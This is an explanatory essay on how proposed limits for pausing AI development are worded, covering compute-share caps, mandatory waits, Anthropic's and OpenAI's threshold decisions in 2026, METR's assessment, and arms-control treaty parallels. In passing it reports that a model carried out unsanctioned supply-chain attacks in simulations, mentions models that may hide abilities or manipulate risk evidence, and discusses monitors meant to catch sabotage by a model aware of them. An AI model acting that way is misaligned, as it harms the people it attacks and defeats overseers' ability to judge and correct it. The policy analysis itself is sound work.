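*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published five days before Pachocki's essay, proposes a limit that doesn't require measuring models. It would limit the share of computing that a company spends on making AI more capable. In the paper's example, a company cuts that share from 66% to 20%, while the share that serves customers rises to 51%. Larsen also co-wrote the critique of the loss limit, and so favours an alternative to it.

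The method has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour), the type of chip, the person responsible and the code or data used.
2. It converts all chips to a common unit and sorts the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, partly with AI and partly by hand.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with an estimate of the error and a description of, say, 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities work.
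4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

The limit covers pretraining, post-training and experiments together, so a company gains nothing by moving work from one to another. It also doesn't depend on which tokenizer a company uses or whether its model hides its abilities. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already provides part of the accounting needed to count all three together, in a snapshot of how the company divides its computing.

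The weak point is deciding which computing to count. Dean and Larsen count computing that has "any positive capabilities effects", and accept that this is hard to define precisely. They say the exact definition matters little as long as nobody can use the uncounted computing in ways that have large effects on capabilities, which leaves the auditor to interpret "large". They also argue that the basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat, and needs stronger auditing to keep the error to about 6%.

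A limit on the share of computing used for capabilities also loosens as a company's total computing grows. Cutting the share from 66% to 20% reduces capabilities computing to less than a third of its previous level. If the company's total computing then grew 3.3-fold, the 20% would provide as many GPU-hours as the 66% had before, and better algorithms would make each hour more productive. A lasting limit would also need a cap on total computing, or a share that falls on a schedule.

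### The "speed limit" in Amodei's second essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company that has trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve the next one.

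Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of 14 days. During those 14 days, Anthropic may use the model only for safety, security and other work that does not make future models more capable. Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

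Suppose a company trains a significantly better model every four months. A 14-day wait would take up at most 12% of that cycle, and a 90-day wait at most 75%. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait therefore looks too short to slow progress much, but it gives testers time to find problems before the new model starts to influence its successor.

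A wait is easy to verify if someone can see the company's internal use of its models, and Amodei wants embedded evaluators who could. It is much less clear which models require a wait. The rule applies when a model is "significantly" more capable, or "advances the frontier" in Anthropic's version, and a company could release a series of small improvements and treat none as significant. The scores Kaplan proposes to track could define "significantly" numerically, for instance as a rise of five points on a shared index since the last wait.

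Amodei's fifth principle is closer to a halt trigger. As Parekh describes it, capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models without matching gains in safety and security. The principle gives no numbers for the thresholds or for what counts as a matching gain.

### The unnumbered condition for going further

| Proposal | Number | Left to words | What lets a company go further |
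|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki's common limits | New capabilities expected at 0.68–0.70; no limit set | The "other measurements" | A "concrete milestone" in understanding and monitoring AI |
| Dean and Larsen's reallocation | 20% of computing, as an example | Which work improves capabilities | A new share, on which the companies would have to agree |
| Amodei's speed limit | 60–90 days; 14 at Anthropic | "Significantly more capable" | The end of the waiting period |
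| Amodei's capability thresholds | None | The thresholds | Matching gains in safety and security |

Only the speed limit has an exact end, and it ends regardless of what the evaluators have found. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) disputes the assumption behind it, that careful work and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. If Mowshowitz is right, 90 days is no better justified than 14.

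Pachocki's milestone would tie the end of a halt to safety, but his example, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, could mean any new monitoring method. To turn it into a test, the companies would have to agree on how many planted acts of sabotage the new monitor must catch, how many false alarms it may raise, and whether it must still work on a model that knows about it. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and thinks a method is unlikely to be found soon. Davidmanheim would therefore begin with a full stop to training, lasting until the companies have agreed on the rules.

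Someone also has to decide whether a company has met the condition, and Larsen and colleagues point out that Pachocki does not say who. A week after his essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI decided when that pause began, and The Rupture Brief notes that Altman and Brockman did not name an outside verifier either.

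## What happens when the decision is left to judgement?

No treaty that would halt AI development is in force, so OpenAI's September pause was voluntary, and company safety frameworks are the best record of how open wording works in practice. Under these frameworks, the company writes the threshold, gathers most of the evidence and decides whether its own model has crossed it. Two decisions from 2026 are documented well enough to follow step by step. Anthropic had to judge whether AI was dramatically speeding up its research, and OpenAI had to judge whether a model had reached its highest danger level for cyberattacks.

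### How companies word their highest levels

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets four thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons. The higher of those two covers AI that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new weapons. Footnotes specify that the scarce experts number perhaps a few hundred, that the team using the AI has millions of dollars, and that the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. But Anthropic names no test for deciding whether an AI can "functionally substitute" for those experts.

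A model can cross the threshold for automated research in two ways. It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It could also contribute to a "dramatic acceleration", in which Anthropic sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities improving at double the earlier rate, with automated research plausibly a substantial cause.

In Anthropic's example of the doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing and make training three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. The new rate has to be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI.

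OpenAI calls its highest level "Critical". For cyberattacks, its *Safety overview* (2026) explains, this means that a model with the right tools and access can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework had a level for AI that had substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates. Anthropic's wording includes a multiple, whereas the others depend on "many", "well-protected" and "substantially".

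### Three definitions in five months

Anthropic reached its present wording by a series of revisions:

| Date | Anthropic's threshold for automated research |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can "significantly advance AI development" |
| March 2025 | Two levels: doing all the work of entry-level AI researchers, and causing a "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling |
| February 2026 | AI that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
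| April 2026 | Double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities |
| July 2026 | The same doubling, but with no crossing if AI only makes up for a slowdown that has other causes |

The February wording could mean either that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. The second is a much lower bar because researchers also need computing for their experiments. Anthropic (2026) chose the first reading in April and described the change as a clarification. The July revision also ruled out a situation that someone might have counted as a crossing. It took effect one week before 15 July, the date for which Anthropic's next Risk Report assessed its models.

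Anthropic explained the July change by saying that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that steady progress would not be a sign of that, even if progress would have slowed without AI. This argument is sensible. But both changes made the threshold harder to cross than it was under the broadest reading of the previous text, and outsiders cannot tell an honest clarification from a convenient one when the same company writes the rule and builds the model.

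In an earlier case, Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had a threshold for AI that could replicate itself and adapt autonomously. In 2024 the scientists at the Beijing meeting made self-copying a red line. That October, Anthropic turned its threshold into a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing but no longer require stricter safeguards, because it had concluded that these abilities didn't need them at the level first considered.

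### What remains of the promise to pause

Until early 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set a fixed consequence for crossing a threshold. Under the May 2025 version, the company could deploy or store a model past a threshold only if the required safeguards were in place, regardless of what its competitors did.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and gave up the unconditional promise. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company says of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

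A promise to delay development survives in two situations. Both require a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that it concludes has crossed the automated-research threshold:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
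- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

Neither situation covers a close race with one careless competitor, which Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. In that case, the company would only "strongly consider" pausing.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes on balance that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change in Anthropic's policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points are fair, and together they suggest that unilateral promises to halt were never very strong, since a company can withdraw one by publishing a new version of its policy.

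### Judging a threshold after the tests wore out

In October 2024 Anthropic moved away from fixed tests and instead required its staff to make "an affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Anthropic also dropped the rule that its tests should leave a sixfold safety margin, and admitted that its tests in one area had never been designed to establish that margin.

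In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level of an entry-level researcher, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Most of the tests had saturated. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the decision in that month's Risk Report rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff who used the model.

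A survey of sixteen people can't settle much. Even if all of them had answered no to a question, up to about 17% of similar staff might still have answered yes, at the 95% confidence level. In its original review, METR (2026) criticised the survey's size, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed on the Risk Report's evidence alone.

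In its next report, published in August, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because its best task-based tests had saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a commentary on a security blog. At least one test still separated the models. On a test of how well AI could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, an unreleased system known as Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5 (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

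The public and private versions of the August report gave different impressions of the main judgement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two "seems plausible". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In the company's own example, a factor of 1.97 rather than 2 would mean a 76-fold yearly gain instead of 81-fold, a difference that nobody can measure. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

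### What METR found, and what it could publish

From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff worked on a deeper assessment of Anthropic. They studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not try out the unreleased models themselves. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The supporting estimates vary a great deal:

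| Estimate | Speed-up | On which side of two? |
|---|---|---|
| METR team's overall judgement | About 2×; 1.3× or 3× would not have surprised them | On the line |
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, main analysis | 1.9×, with an interval of 1.5–2.8× | Unclear |
| The same index, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1× to 2.9× | Unclear |
| The same index, including other companies' models | 1.4× | Below |
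| Staff's sense of their own speed, in informal polls | About 12× | Measures something else |

The last two rows come from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) and from Brinsa. With an estimate centred on two and that much spread, the chance that the true figure is above two is close to 50%.

The 12× and the 2× need not conflict. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) connects them with a simple model. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see its redacted parts. In Anthropic's example, the yearly gain rises from 9-fold to 81-fold while computing still grows threefold, so better methods have to supply a 27-fold gain instead of threefold, which is three years' worth of improvement in one. If progress on methods depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing for experiments, tripling its pace with no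 extra computing takes 3², or nine, times as much labour. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

The model is rough, as she says, but it shows how much depended on the choice made in April between the two readings. Anthropic would have been far past a threshold of double productivity by October.

METR also had to judge what caused the speed-up. Its staff confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. They thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up in October 2026 to AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led people to try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share due to AI.

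Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. Mowshowitz's commentary on the assessment, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), points out that outsiders who looked only at released models could reasonably conclude that progress had jumped once, with no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models make that conclusion hard to defend.

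The redactions resulted from how much the team was allowed to see. A few weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had worked only from Anthropic's internal report for METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review but did neither. The later team saw far more, including much that a competitor would want. A halt treaty would face the same problem, because the best evidence about whether AI is speeding up research would also help others speed it up.

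Three parties have applied the definition and reached different answers. Anthropic wrote in early November, in a filing made before it offered shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed it, though it agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Cotra thinks that Anthropic has crossed it. The baseline explains part of the disagreement, since Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later pace look more dramatic than it was.

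### Who made the ruling

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" about whether a risk assessment is adequate. Dario Amodei and Sam McCandlish, who held those posts in 2026, both co-founded the company. The policy bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in Anthropic, but these two have about as large a stake as anyone. The board and an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI is just as risky.

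Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the section on whether Anthropic's models might be misaligned. Anthropic's own policy warns that AI systems may come to do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, and that people should then suspect manipulated evidence.

Anthropic must get an outside review in two cases. The first is when it has concluded that a model crossed the research threshold and has heavily redacted the report. Anthropic or its oversight body decides whether both conditions are met. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review, which Anthropic may keep private. Anthropic let METR conduct a review even though it had not concluded that a model had crossed the threshold, but another company, or Anthropic in a worse year, could do only what is required.

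### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI decided faster. On the night of 6 August, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model called Astra, and it published this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September it had rated the model Critical, a first for any OpenAI model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It released GPT-6 Astra to the public two days later.

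The halt clause that the Global Call's organisers quote stops development at this level only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a public release in four weeks, and a stronger successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in mid-November. Anyone who read the clause as a halt trigger would have expected a longer stop.

OpenAI did add protections. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of the saved copies of the model, and monitoring. Before the release, OpenAI explained that only a group of testers could use the most advanced cyber abilities at first, with defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The company also warned that its safeguards might mistakenly slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. That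 is a commercial cost, though a much smaller one than withholding the model.

Outside tests mostly supported the rating, but not conclusively. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, tested whether models could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. A numerical trigger that required one Elite success would have left Astra unrated, while a trigger set at half of the easy challenges would have led to the rating.

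The strongest evidence came after both models were on sale. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that both had broken into its hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, and GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The conditions favoured the attacker, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were active, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. The institute still thinks the result supports OpenAI's rating of both models.

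The rating covers a model's ability but not its willingness to use that ability. In late September, AISI (the same institute) reported in a blog post that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. If OpenAI's halt clause had required waiting for results like these, Astra would have been released at least three weeks later.

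### The answer "we cannot rule it out"

Both companies were left uncertain, which a yes-or-no trigger doesn't allow for. Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out its research threshold in February, and OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical in August. Both took precautions because of this doubt. Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5, though its policy at the time required one only for models past the threshold. OpenAI announced its doubt publicly and restricted access.

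This works fairly well for safeguards, because a company can add some now and more later, but a halt is harder to apply gradually. If doubt counted as a crossing, Anthropic would have had to stop in February, even though METR agreed at the time that the risk was very low. If only a proven crossing counted, Anthropic could still be training now, even though its own staff and METR have been unable to agree on a number. A treaty that uses the phrase has to specify in advance what happens when it is unclear whether a line has been crossed, and neither company had done so for stopping development.

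### The case for judgement

People using judgement can consider evidence that no test records. METR's finding rests on interviews, staffing figures and training data as well as benchmark scores, which alone would support anything from no real change to almost a tripling. Under a fixed rule of "halt at 2.0 on the index", the score of 1.9 would have meant no halt, despite that uncertainty. METR's staff could also consider other explanations, such as hiring and growth in computing, which a score cannot separate from automation.

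Judgement has also led companies to act early. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 even though the uplift result was within the company's acceptable range. OpenAI warned about Astra almost four months before the institute's December result, and a threshold set at the Elite level would not have triggered that warning. Companies have even stopped work on their own judgement, as OpenAI did in September and Anthropic is doing by delaying its next pretraining run.

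The precautions that followed were not always sound, though. According to the rud.is commentary, in August Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers (the filters that block dangerous requests) that it had missed for eleven months, and raised its past estimate of the risk from existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Deciding early to add safeguards doesn't help much if nobody outside the company checks that they work.

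The early actions are also limited evidence about halts. With Opus 4 and Astra, the judgement that a model might be dangerous led to safeguards that let the company keep selling it. OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay did slow progress, but the companies chose their timing and can end them when they like.

Mowshowitz expects companies to change a threshold if crossing it seems harmless, and to act before reaching it if the danger is obvious. The threshold's wording therefore matters mainly when the danger is real but the evidence is mixed, as with Anthropic's research threshold in the summer of 2026. In such cases, someone who would lose money by deciding that the threshold has been crossed will usually want more proof than someone who would not.

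## What have arms-control treaties done with the same choice?

Governments that limit weapons have often had to choose between numerical limits and open wording. Usually each government judges its rival's compliance, and a suspicious government may gain by finding a violation. A company applying its own safety framework gains by finding that its model has not crossed a line.

### The 150-kiloton limit

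The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, bans underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. Yield is the energy an explosion releases. A kiloton is 10^12 calories, roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.

Timerbaev (2007), one of the Soviet negotiators, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that the delegations finished the text in about three weeks but left the yield limit blank. Soviet weapons agencies wanted a graduated scheme that allowed one or two explosions above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on for smaller yields. The Soviet delegation set this aside, partly because it would have needed stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept.

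Ten years later, a former aide to Henry Kissinger told Timerbaev how the leaders had filled in the blank. The American military wanted 600 kilotons. Kissinger thought that was too high and agreed on 200 with the Soviet foreign minister. He then had President Nixon propose 150 at the Moscow summit. Brezhnev left the room with two colleagues, came back and accepted.

The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests in the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty does not correspond to any physical threshold. The limit was easy for the United States and the Soviet Union to accept because both had almost finished developing their largest warheads, and it took effect only in March 1976.

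The Threshold Test Ban Treaty left out "peaceful" nuclear explosions, such as those for digging canals. Since nobody can tell these from weapon tests, negotiators spent another year and a half on a companion treaty that set the same limit for each explosion. AI treaty drafts that exempt training for medicine or safety research could need a similar fix.

### From seismic waves to kilotons

Each government had to infer the other's yields from seismic waves, using a formula of this kind:

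m = a + b log Y

Here m is the seismic magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, the logarithm is to base 10, and a and b are constants that scientists estimate from explosions of known yield. Solving for the yield gives

Y = 10^((m − a)/b)

*The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) gives a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 for Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, the main Soviet test site, in the formula magnitude = a + b log10(yield in kilotons). A 150-kiloton test there should have a magnitude of about 6.08. Estimated yield is 10^((magnitude − a)/b), so an error of 0.35 in a makes the estimate wrong by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9.

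American scientists risked an error of this size because they had based their formula mostly on explosions in Nevada. Hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of an explosion's seismic energy, while the cold, solid rock beneath Semipalatinsk transmits it strongly, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress. Under the Nevada formula that Khalturin and colleagues quote, m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y, a Soviet test of 150 kilotons would look like a test of about 470 kilotons.

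The remedy is to subtract a correction, called the bias, from Soviet magnitudes. The table shows how different corrections change the estimated yield of a Soviet test of magnitude 6.2, about the highest level reached after 1976. The estimates use a formula for large Nevada tests, log Y = 1.25m − 4.95, from Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*.

| Correction | Where it comes from | Estimated yield |
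|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nevada formula without adjustment | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2 | US government's choice in 1977 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | Best fit for the other main Soviet site, Novaya Zemlya | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | Evernden and Marsh's value for Semipalatinsk | 173 kilotons |

Even the estimate in the last row is above the limit. Evernden and Marsh thought the Soviet tests might have slightly exceeded 150 kilotons, but the true correction might also be larger or the formula slightly off. A correction of 0.5 would bring the estimate down to 150 kilotons.

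### How the correction became an accusation

Evernden and Marsh complain that the government chose 0.2 without explanation, although the evidence pointed to at least 0.40. Critics on the other side attacked the same decision as too generous. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, objects that the new method "in effect cut estimates of these yields in half". The number in the treaty was clear, but both sides disputed the number that the government used to apply it.

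In 1985 the Reagan administration found that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation". *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Reagan, 1987) left that finding in place while officials were still reviewing their methods. Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing that year, recalls in *Presidential Report to the Congress* that six agencies split three to three. The arms control agency and the two military bodies thought a violation was probable, while the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not. Reagan sided with the first group, and Hafemeister believes the aim was to resist Soviet calls for a complete test ban. Measurements at Semipalatinsk later supported the larger correction to yield estimates that Hafemeister's side had favored.

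The Office of Technology Assessment had a simpler explanation for the high readings. If a country tests exactly at a limit, measurement error will put roughly half of its tests above it. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above 150 kilotons, and so did about as many American tests when analysts used the same method.

Random error of this kind does little to hide cheating. If estimates are within a factor of two of the truth 95% of the time, a 200-kiloton test has about a 21% chance of measuring below 150 kilotons, but the chance that three such tests all do so is under 1%. A systematic error is more dangerous because it shifts every estimate in the same direction, and more tests do not reveal it.

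The negotiators had expected occasional breaches. *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes an understanding that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation, though either side could ask for consultations. So even with an exact numerical limit, the parties still had to judge whether a breach was "slight".

### What the 1990 protocol changed

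Under the original treaty, the two sides would exchange geological data and the yields of some past explosions only when they ratified it. These data would have helped to correct the bias, but the US Senate would not agree to ratify the treaty, partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough. The treaty also had no provision for checking the data independently.

The governments resolved the dispute in 1988 by measuring explosions at each other's test sites. One method, CORRTEX, uses an electrical cable in a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable's working length shortens indicates the yield. President Bush withdrew the accusation in 1990.

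The limit stayed at 150 kilotons, but a new protocol specified how to measure compliance. According to the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's text of the treaty (1974) and its protocol, the other side may measure the shock wave on site and record seismic waves at designated stations for any test planned above 50 kilotons. It may inspect the site of any test planned above 35 kilotons. Two or more explosions inside a two-kilometre circle and within a tenth of a second count as one test, and their yields are added. If a country conducts few large tests, its rival may still measure some of the smaller ones so it can keep practising its methods.

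The treaty entered into force in December 1990, more than sixteen years after the leaders had chosen the number.

### "Nuclear explosion" without a definition

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits any nuclear weapon test explosion "or any other nuclear explosion", but it does not define "nuclear explosion", as a British minister confirmed to Parliament in 1999 (Hansard, *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*). According to Goldblat (1997), the controversy arose because negotiators could not agree whether the ban covered hydronuclear experiments, which release only a small amount of nuclear energy.

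The United States wanted the five recognised nuclear powers to agree privately to allow tests equivalent to up to 4 pounds (1.8 kg) of TNT, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. That is about 80 million times less than 150 kilotons. China feared that it lacked the technology for such small tests and wanted to ban any test "which releases nuclear energy". It refused to count a four-pound limit as zero, while other nuclear powers wanted a much higher allowance. France backed a complete ban on 10 August 1995, and President Clinton backed "a true zero yield ban" the next day, the Acronym Institute reports.

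Zero was probably easier to agree on than any small number because each small number favoured the countries that could learn most from tests of that size. But the treaty text doesn't contain the word "zero". An analysis published by FAS shows that the nuclear powers had earlier tried to avoid a definition and rely on a common understanding among themselves. A few years before, the 1990 protocol had defined an explosion as "the release of nuclear energy from an explosive canister", which is close to what China wanted.

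The ban does not cover all weapons work, as Evans points out in *Remedying the Limitations of the CTBT*. Countries may still run computer simulations and subcritical tests, in which the chain reaction cannot sustain itself. Disputes continue over very small explosions. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard, which Russia denied. Seismic data can hardly settle such a dispute, because a yield of four pounds is roughly a millionth of the one to two kilotons below which the Office of Technology Assessment expected monitoring to become much harder.

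A limit of zero also fails if it is unclear whose weapons count. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required each party to eliminate all of "its" missiles in certain classes. In 1990 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union had transferred SS-23 missiles to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria before the treaty took effect, and it found a probable violation. Hafemeister notes that American negotiators had not asked about such arrangements, partly because they did not want to discuss missiles that West Germany owned and operated with the United States. If an AI agreement covered only a company's own models, the company could use the same gap by having a partner do the training.

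### "No justification" for a germ

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The wording covers organisms that nobody had discovered or engineered in 1972, so advances in biology have not made it obsolete. But it sets no quantity above which a stock for vaccine research counts as a stock for weapons, and the convention created no inspectorate to decide.

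Reagan's 1987 report paraphrases the exception as allowing "a small quantity" for peaceful purposes, but the treaty does not mention a small quantity. A vaccine manufacturer may need a large quantity, while a few grams could be illegal if meant for an attack. A government that used the report's phrase to set a quantity limit would therefore accuse innocent laboratories and miss guilty ones.

The report also accused the Soviet Union of maintaining an offensive biological weapons programme, citing activity at suspect facilities. Moscow denied such charges for years, but in 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. Other countries had no means of proving the accusation under the convention because it gave them no right to inspect the facilities. Better wording of the ban would not have solved this problem, since a secret programme to make weapons had no peaceful justification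 on any reading.

### From "ABM mode" to kilometres per second

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range nuclear missiles but not ordinary air defences. To separate the two, it covered interceptors "of a type tested in an ABM mode" (Fredsakademiet, *Treaty Between the United States*) and barred testing other missiles in that mode. It did not define "ABM mode".

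American officials repeatedly questioned Soviet compliance. Most of the problems fell into "gray" areas, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000), and the two sides wrote agreed statements to clear some of them up. From 1978, both were barred from testing air-defence and ABM components at the same time. Even so, Reagan's report calls the evidence on such tests "insufficient fully to assess compliance" but concludes that the Soviet Union "probably has violated" the ban.

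In 1997 the United States and Russia finally agreed on numbers, because both wanted defences against shorter-range missiles. The first agreed statement, published by FAS (1997), treats a system as not tested in an ABM mode if it meets three conditions:

- its interceptor flies at no more than 3 km per second;
- the target missile flies at no more than 5 km per second;
- the target missile's range is no more than 3,500 km.

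These limits make physical sense because an intercontinental missile reaches about 7 km per second, and intercepting a much slower target is weaker evidence that a system could stop one. A second statement, also published by FAS, applies the same target limits to faster interceptors and bans space-based ones.

For interceptors faster than 3 km per second, each country still had to judge for itself whether a system complied, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*. The presidents' joint statement in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997) added that neither side planned land-based interceptors faster than 5.5 km per second, but it did not set that speed as a limit. The numerical thresholds therefore settled compliance for slower systems but left it open to dispute for faster ones, which were more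 likely to threaten strategic missiles. The 1997 agreements never took effect, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

### Chemical weapons: a purpose, three lists and a set of tonnages

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a qualitative rule with measurable thresholds. It counts every toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. It also lists particular chemicals in three schedules, with thresholds that determine what governments must declare and which sites international inspectors may visit.

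| Schedule | Example | Figure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | 1 tonne for a whole country, counting all Schedule 1 chemicals | No country may hold more, even for permitted purposes |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | 1 tonne a year at a plant; 10 tonnes | Declaration; inspection |
| 3 | Phosgene, a poison gas with industrial uses | 30 tonnes a year at a plant; 200 tonnes at a site | Declaration; inspection |

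Apart from the 1-tonne ceiling, the figures determine where inspectors spend their time, not what is forbidden. Legality depends on purpose, so a plant may make 500 tonnes of phosgene for plastics, but a terrorist may not make one kilogram for an attack.

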